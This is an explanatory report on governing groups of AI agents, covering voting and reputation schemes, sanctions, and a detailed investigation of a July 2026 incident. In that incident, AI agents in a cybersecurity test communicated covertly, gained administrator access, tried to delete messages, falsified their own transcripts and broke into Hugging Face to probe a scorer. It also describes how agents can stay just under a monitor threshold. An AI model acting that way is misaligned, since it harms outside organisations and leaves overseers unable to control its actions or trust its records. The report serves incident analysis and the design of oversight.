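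Törnberg therefore proposes testing the rules on *matched populations*: groups with the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. One population might have compulsory reviewing and another voluntary reviewing. To find out whether rules interact, researchers could also vary secret first verdicts, which would give four populations:

| | Open first verdicts | Secret first verdicts |
|---|---|---|
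| Voluntary reviewing | Population A | Population B |
| Compulsory reviewing | Population C | Population D |

If secrecy helped only when reviewing was compulsory, D would do better than C, but B would do no better than A. Each combination would need many separate runs because agents in one population influence one another, so 100 agents under one rule provide something closer to one observation than to 100.

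He wants researchers to measure what a population of agents can do separately from whether it stays within its authorised goals. They could test ability with problems that have known answers or papers with planted errors, and test compliance by checking whether agents resist unauthorised coordination. A population might find more errors and also break more rules, and a single combined score would hide this. These tests cannot settle whether the goals themselves are legitimate.

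### Correcting shared knowledge

Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal that research agents use through a software interface. It implements five of his principles, including reciprocal reviewing and corrections after publication. The journal assigns responsibility to lasting operators, records which model produced each contribution, and publishes its rules and a log of decisions. Credits for reviewing could encourage careless reviews or deals between operators, so Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews too. He has not yet reported results from the journal.

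A more detailed procedure comes from Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*. It covers a shared knowledge base where agents propose, accept, dispute and retract entries:

1. An agent proposes an entry. If no eligible agent objects within a few hours, the system accepts it.
2. If an agent objects, reviewers may discuss the entry and then vote in secret. Reviewers with better records have more weight.
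3. If the vote is unclear, an arbiter examines whether the process was fair and makes a decision. If someone contests that decision, the case goes to a person.

An agent's own record gives it a score of *α* / (*α* + *β*), where *α* and *β* both start at 1. Good outcomes raise *α* and bad ones raise *β*, so an agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75. An agent's final voting weight also reflects how much other trusted agents trust it.

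Johnson's simulation accepted an entry if its weighted vote total was at least 0.6 and rejected it if the total was −0.3 or less. Suppose two reviewers with weights of 0.35 vote for an entry and one with a weight of 0.8 votes against it. A simple majority would accept the entry, but the weighted total is 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.8 = −0.1, so under the full procedure it would go to an arbiter.

A trusted agent can later dispute an accepted entry. New reviewers then decide whether to retract it, and they need stronger grounds to do so than the original reviewers needed to accept it. The entry stays visible during an ordinary dispute. That may be fine for an encyclopaedia, but Planner could buy from X while reviewers were still debating "X €12", so the purchasing group should quarantine a disputed price before reviewing it.

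Johnson tested part of the procedure on 100 simulated agents that each followed a fixed pattern, such as voting honestly, approving everything, or copying the most trusted voter. Each run had 1,000 entries, and each setting had 30 runs. The table shows how many of the accepted entries were good.

| Method | 40% of agents honest | 25% of agents honest |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50.9% | 43.0% |
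| One trusted agent decides | 69.0% | 62.1% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Johnson's procedure | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| The same, without secret votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| The same, without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |

The procedure's advantage over a majority vote grew from 3.5 to 6.7 points as honest agents became scarcer. Secret votes mattered most, and without them the procedure did worse than the majority vote. This result partly follows from the experiment's design, because Johnson programmed some agents to copy any vote they could see. But the recommendation is still sensible, because secret first votes are easy to add and real agents also abandon correct answers under pressure from others.

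Discussion made no significant difference, though the simulation modeled it only as a small boost to participants' accuracy, with no actual arguments. Reputation may work less well than the table suggests. Agents gained it mostly by voting with the weighted majority, so if most of them shared a misconception, those who repeated it would gain influence.

Johnson also replayed human ratings of 1,670 notes from X's Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts. The procedure matched the programme's final decisions 98.9% of the time, and a majority vote matched them 99.1% of the time. The procedure did 1.5 points better than the majority vote on notes with 5 to 15 ratings, but 3.2 points worse on those with more than 200. Reputation therefore seems most useful when few reviewers take part.

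### What a sanction can achieve

A penalty works on people partly because they remember it and want to avoid another. An agent may start its next task with no memory of the last one, and its operator can copy or rename it. A sanction therefore has to apply to something that stays the same across tasks, copies and names.

| Penalty falls on | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Scout's notes wait for a check | A new copy may start with full permissions |
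| A deposit | The marketplace keeps part of the money that X lodged when it joined | Small operators may not be able to afford one |
| The operator | The marketplace lowers the limits on all of X's agents | X may register again under another name |

These penalties suit different tiers. Under singular governance, a company that fines its own agent only moves money between its own accounts, so it should change the agent's permissions or fix the agent instead. Deposits and penalties on operators make more sense in a federated marketplace, which can check who its members are. In an open system, a company may be able to do little more than refuse further business.

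Enough new identities can also outvote trusted agents. Johnson gives newcomers a small fixed weight, but if this were 0.05 and a trusted agent's were 0.8, 17 newcomers could outvote the trusted agent. He acknowledges the problem and suggests limiting how fast anyone can create identities and charging operators to register.

A more basic problem is punishing the wrong agent. If attribution names the right agent 60% of the time, close to the rate Chen and colleagues found with full traces, 40 of every 100 sanctions punish the wrong agent, and the agent at fault goes unpunished. The errors may also fall repeatedly on the agents where the failure shows up, so Buyer could keep losing its permissions for Scout's mistakes.

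Mistaken sanctions weaken deterrence too. Let *f* be the chance that an agent receives a sanction although it behaved well. The condition then becomes:

**(*p* − *f*) × *S* ≥ gain from misbehaving**

With *p* at 60% and *f* at zero, a sanction of €167 is enough to offset a gain of €100. The sanction has to rise to €200 if *f* is 10%, and to €1,000 if *f* is 50%. Raising the penalty to make up for poor attribution therefore does more harm to innocent agents and their operators.

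Appeals can help if they rely on new evidence. Suppose the operator of every sanctioned agent appeals, and a panel clears 80% of the wrongly sanctioned agents but also 10% of those at fault. Then 54 correct and 8 mistaken sanctions remain of the original 100, so the share of mistakes falls from 40% to about 13%. A panel that only reread the original attribution would probably repeat many of its errors. Until the appeal is over, the company should use only measures it can easily reverse, such as extra checks.

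Many of the errors in the purchasing example don't warrant punishment. Scout gained nothing from swapping two digits, and a fine wouldn't help it read more accurately. For agents that seem broken, Johnson proposes quarantine, which limits their influence without counting as an offence and ends when the operator repairs them or a deadline passes. Random errors would suggest a fault, and errors that consistently favour one side would suggest intent. This distinction is reasonable but untested, and a faulty agent can also err consistently in one direction.

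Sanctions make more sense when an agent or its operator gains from breaking a rule, as the colluding firms did. Even in such cases, the evidence comes mainly from one experiment. In Johnson's simulation, the formal sanctions never came into effect, and switching them off changed nothing.

### Transfer, capture and thin evidence

Human institutions may work differently for agents. Pierucci and colleagues accept that agents may lack anything like guilt or concern for their reputation, and conclude that enforcement must rely entirely on formal penalties. But this assumes that agents respond to penalties. The firms in the collusion experiment had instructions to maximise profit, so a fine worked directly against their goal. Planner has no profit of its own, so a fine might not influence it. Ruan adds that adversarial agents will treat institutions as obstacles to get around.

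Agents can also evade or manipulate monitors. The Oracle in the collusion experiment was ordinary code, so agents could not persuade it to change a verdict, but agents can learn to stay just within a fixed threshold. To recover its standing, a firm needed a concentration index of at most 0.65. The index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, so a firm with 77% of a product's sales would pass (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65), though the separate test for specialisation might still flag it. A monitor that uses a language model can respond to more varied behaviour, but Johnson warns that text hidden in an entry could manipulate its reviewers.

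People can capture a monitor too. If the IT department runs the harness, sets the thresholds and judges complaints, it can quietly excuse its own mistakes. Dividing these jobs makes this harder, and so does giving whoever hears appeals direct access to the original records. Dividing the jobs also slows decisions, so stopping an agent should not require a committee's approval.

The evidence for all these designs is thin. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a real society of agents needs individual goals, shared rules, autonomy, and many members who interact over time. No existing system meets this standard. The collusion experiment used language models but only two firms. Johnson's simulation had 100 agents, but they followed scripts and could not invent a way around the rules.

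Rules matter even in a group of five purchasing agents, and the company can test them directly. It could run many copies of the group on the same month of past purchases, with the same planted errors and no real orders, and require a check before each write to shared memory in half of the copies. It could then count the errors caught and the sound orders delayed to judge whether the rule is worth adopting.

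## Investigating incidents and the legal duty to keep records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated. OpenAI also gave access to two people from METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three researchers published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

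### Preserve the records

Repairs can destroy evidence, so investigators need copies made before any repair starts. In the purchasing group, someone should save Scout's wrong note, X's page, every version of the price table and the agents' configurations before Scout corrects anything.

OpenAI's technical report describes an earlier incident, on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The staff took the service offline, saved its storage and rebuilt it. The rebuild wiped the agents' first message board, but OpenAI could still date its posts back to May, probably because it had the saved copy.

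The copy of the second board was less secure because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the service that held the board. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages. They found no successful deletions but couldn't rule them out. Regular copies kept out of the agents' reach would have removed most of that doubt.

OpenAI also locked away the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. This was sensible containment, but because the outside researchers couldn't query the model, they couldn't test a suspected cause by rerunning those agents with one step changed.

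Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions recovered from logs on a machine the agents had used. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It used an open model on its own computers instead, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises others to have one ready before an incident.

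### Fix the timeline

The outside researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and reasoning. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To estimate these, the researchers looked for steps where an agent had seen the current time and spaced the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:20 at step 60, they would place step 50 at 10:10.

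They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so this test is a poor guide to accuracy in long stretches without any.

These estimates are good enough to show that most activity on the board turned to Hugging Face on 11 July, but not to show reliably which of two agents acted first within the same minute. A harness that saved the time of every action would have made the reconstruction unnecessary.

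### Test rival explanations

The accounts differ most on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were trying to obtain the test's solutions, and Hugging Face's timeline gives the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them.

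These explanations predict different behaviour once an agent has its answer. An agent that wanted only the answer would have no reason to keep attacking. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding their answers, because they were worried about the scorer.

The researchers also had a model label the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main motive for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check the labels closely, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out its actual motives.

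OpenAI's August summary still calls looking up solutions a primary motive. The evidence for the scorer explanation is stronger, but the agents probably had both motives. They were also wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version never checked how they got their answers.

### State what is missing

A large collection of records can still omit most of what happened. The outside researchers at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete the set was, the researchers took random messages from the board and looked among the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and traced 25%.

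OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers could now match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent, and 93 of them to the exact action. They estimated that the final collection held slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The rest was missing mainly because restarts had erased some steps and some transcripts ended early.

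The purchasing company could run the same test by picking 100 orders from X's log and looking for each one in Buyer's trace. The test can't reveal messages that both records lack. In the July incident, some agents also communicated outside the main board.

The larger collection changed the numbers, and only after examining it did the researchers discover that agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Every case they found was a small, obvious experiment, but more skilful tampering might leave no visible sign.

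No team could have read all this text in six days, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and one analysis played down a plainly deceptive action. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident they would have caught them. Having a model from another company repeat the main analyses would have been a useful check.

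OpenAI chose the dates for the investigation, which didn't cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the planned fixes would work. The July reports therefore give a much firmer account of what the agents did than of why the models were inclined to do it. METR wants independent investigations to cover causes in training too, but acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

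### Notify those affected

A first notice shouldn't wait for a complete explanation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew which model was responsible or whether the attack had affected customers' data. It also informed the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data.

An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents' activity. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same outside account. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July.

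Notification was slower in a case involving a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June. OpenAI discovered it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after the discovery and at least ten weeks after the access.

Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion into its systems and could protect itself before OpenAI called. A delay matters more to an organisation that hasn't noticed anything, because it depends on being told. In the Medicare case, a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the delay after discovery, since discovering an incident earlier requires better monitoring.

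### Publish the findings

To judge a report, outsiders need to know what its authors could see and what was removed. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The researchers stated at the top that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that they had accepted free computing credits but no payment, and that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting decisions.

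A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. This would help most when publication conflicts with a company's interests, but a company is unlikely to grant such access voluntarily.

According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face published code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI published mostly text and a table of events and left out the instructions it gave the agents. Some details could help attackers and should stay private. A reasonable minimum for shared incident data would be dated events, model versions, the agents' instructions, how investigators selected the records, and what they redacted.

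### Check that the remedy works

The July intrusion followed a repair that had seemed to work. One OpenAI team had noticed the first message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents in the same cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had a new message board and internet access again. The leaders handling the outage hadn't understood why the first board mattered.

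The repair had closed particular routes but left the agents with the same reasons to look for others. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A better check would have been to run the same agents on the same tasks in a sealed copy of the system and look for any unapproved communication.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so this is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different one.

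### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's main logging duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure.

| Subject | Who is responsible | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Provider of a high-risk system | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| Retention | Provider and deployer, for logs they control | Keep the logs for at least six months |
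| Serious incidents | Provider of a high-risk system | Report within 15 days of learning of the incident, 10 if someone died, or 2 for the most widespread or disruptive cases |
| Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Provider of the model | Report without undue delay |

The Act also restricts how a provider can change a high-risk system before telling the authorities, if the change could affect a later investigation. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

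Even then, many groups of agents will fall outside these rules. Buying boxes isn't a high-risk use, so the purchasing company would have no duty under the Act to log Planner's decision. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover the research model behind most of the July attack.

In the United States, Illinois SB 315 addresses audits, and California has a registry for auditors. These measures can help outsiders check a company's claims, but auditors can examine a handoff only if it was recorded.

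None of the EU duties in the table is specific to groups of agents from several providers. Each provider or deployer is responsible for its own system, and nobody has to combine the logs. The Act requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and the suppliers of their components, but these are hard to make in advance if an agent chooses another company's agent during a task.

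### The argument for mandatory traceability

Srinivasan, a law student, argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that legislators should require traceability before harm occurs and courts have to improvise. Suppose Planner picks another company's price-comparison agent, which calls a third company's currency agent. The combined result is wrong and costs the purchasing company €3,000.

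Srinivasan identifies a problem with each of the usual legal approaches. Product liability treats components as fixed parts that a manufacturer chose, but here an agent chose them. Holding a principal liable for its agent requires that someone authorised the action, and no person authorised this combination. Dividing fault among several companies requires evidence of what each one contributed. California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't settle how several companies should share the loss.

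She proposes three measures. Companies would log every handoff, including the agent, its instructions, its output and its developer. Each agent would have a verifiable identity linked to a developer. Legislators would also choose a rule for sharing losses:

| Rule | Effect on the €3,000 loss |
|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | The purchasing company can recover the full amount from any liable company |
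| Proportional fault | A company found 20% at fault pays €600 |
| Rebuttable presumption | The developer of the agent that coordinated the work pays, unless it can show that another company should |

Proportional fault depends most heavily on good records. Under the other two rules, the injured company could recover its loss with less evidence, but the company that pays would still need records to reclaim money from the others.

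### Cost, privacy and secrecy

The $400,000 in computing credits for the July investigation comes to about $300 per transcript, not counting salaries. Logging handoffs would be much cheaper than analysing millions of words of reasoning after an attack. But even a small developer that never had an incident would have to build and secure the logging system.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the longer records are kept, the more customer details and passwords a thief can steal. The logs from the July attack contained working credentials.

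Companies have legitimate secrets too, and OpenAI redacted parts of the July report to protect its intellectual property. But if companies can withhold whatever they call secret, the logs may be useless in a dispute, so an independent auditor or court should be able to see the full log entries, even if the other companies can't.

A mandate would also miss some failures. The July agents communicated through a channel that OpenAI hadn't intended for messages, so a rule that covered only approved handoffs wouldn't have required a record of those messages. Log formats are also still changing, so a law that specified one now could soon be out of date.

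These objections are stronger against logging everything than against a narrower rule. Legislators could start by requiring records of handoffs between companies that lead to spending, changes to another organisation's records or the release of personal data. Each company could keep the full text for a limited period and a hash of it for longer, and preserve both once it learns of a dispute. The law could specify what a record must show and leave the format to standards bodies.
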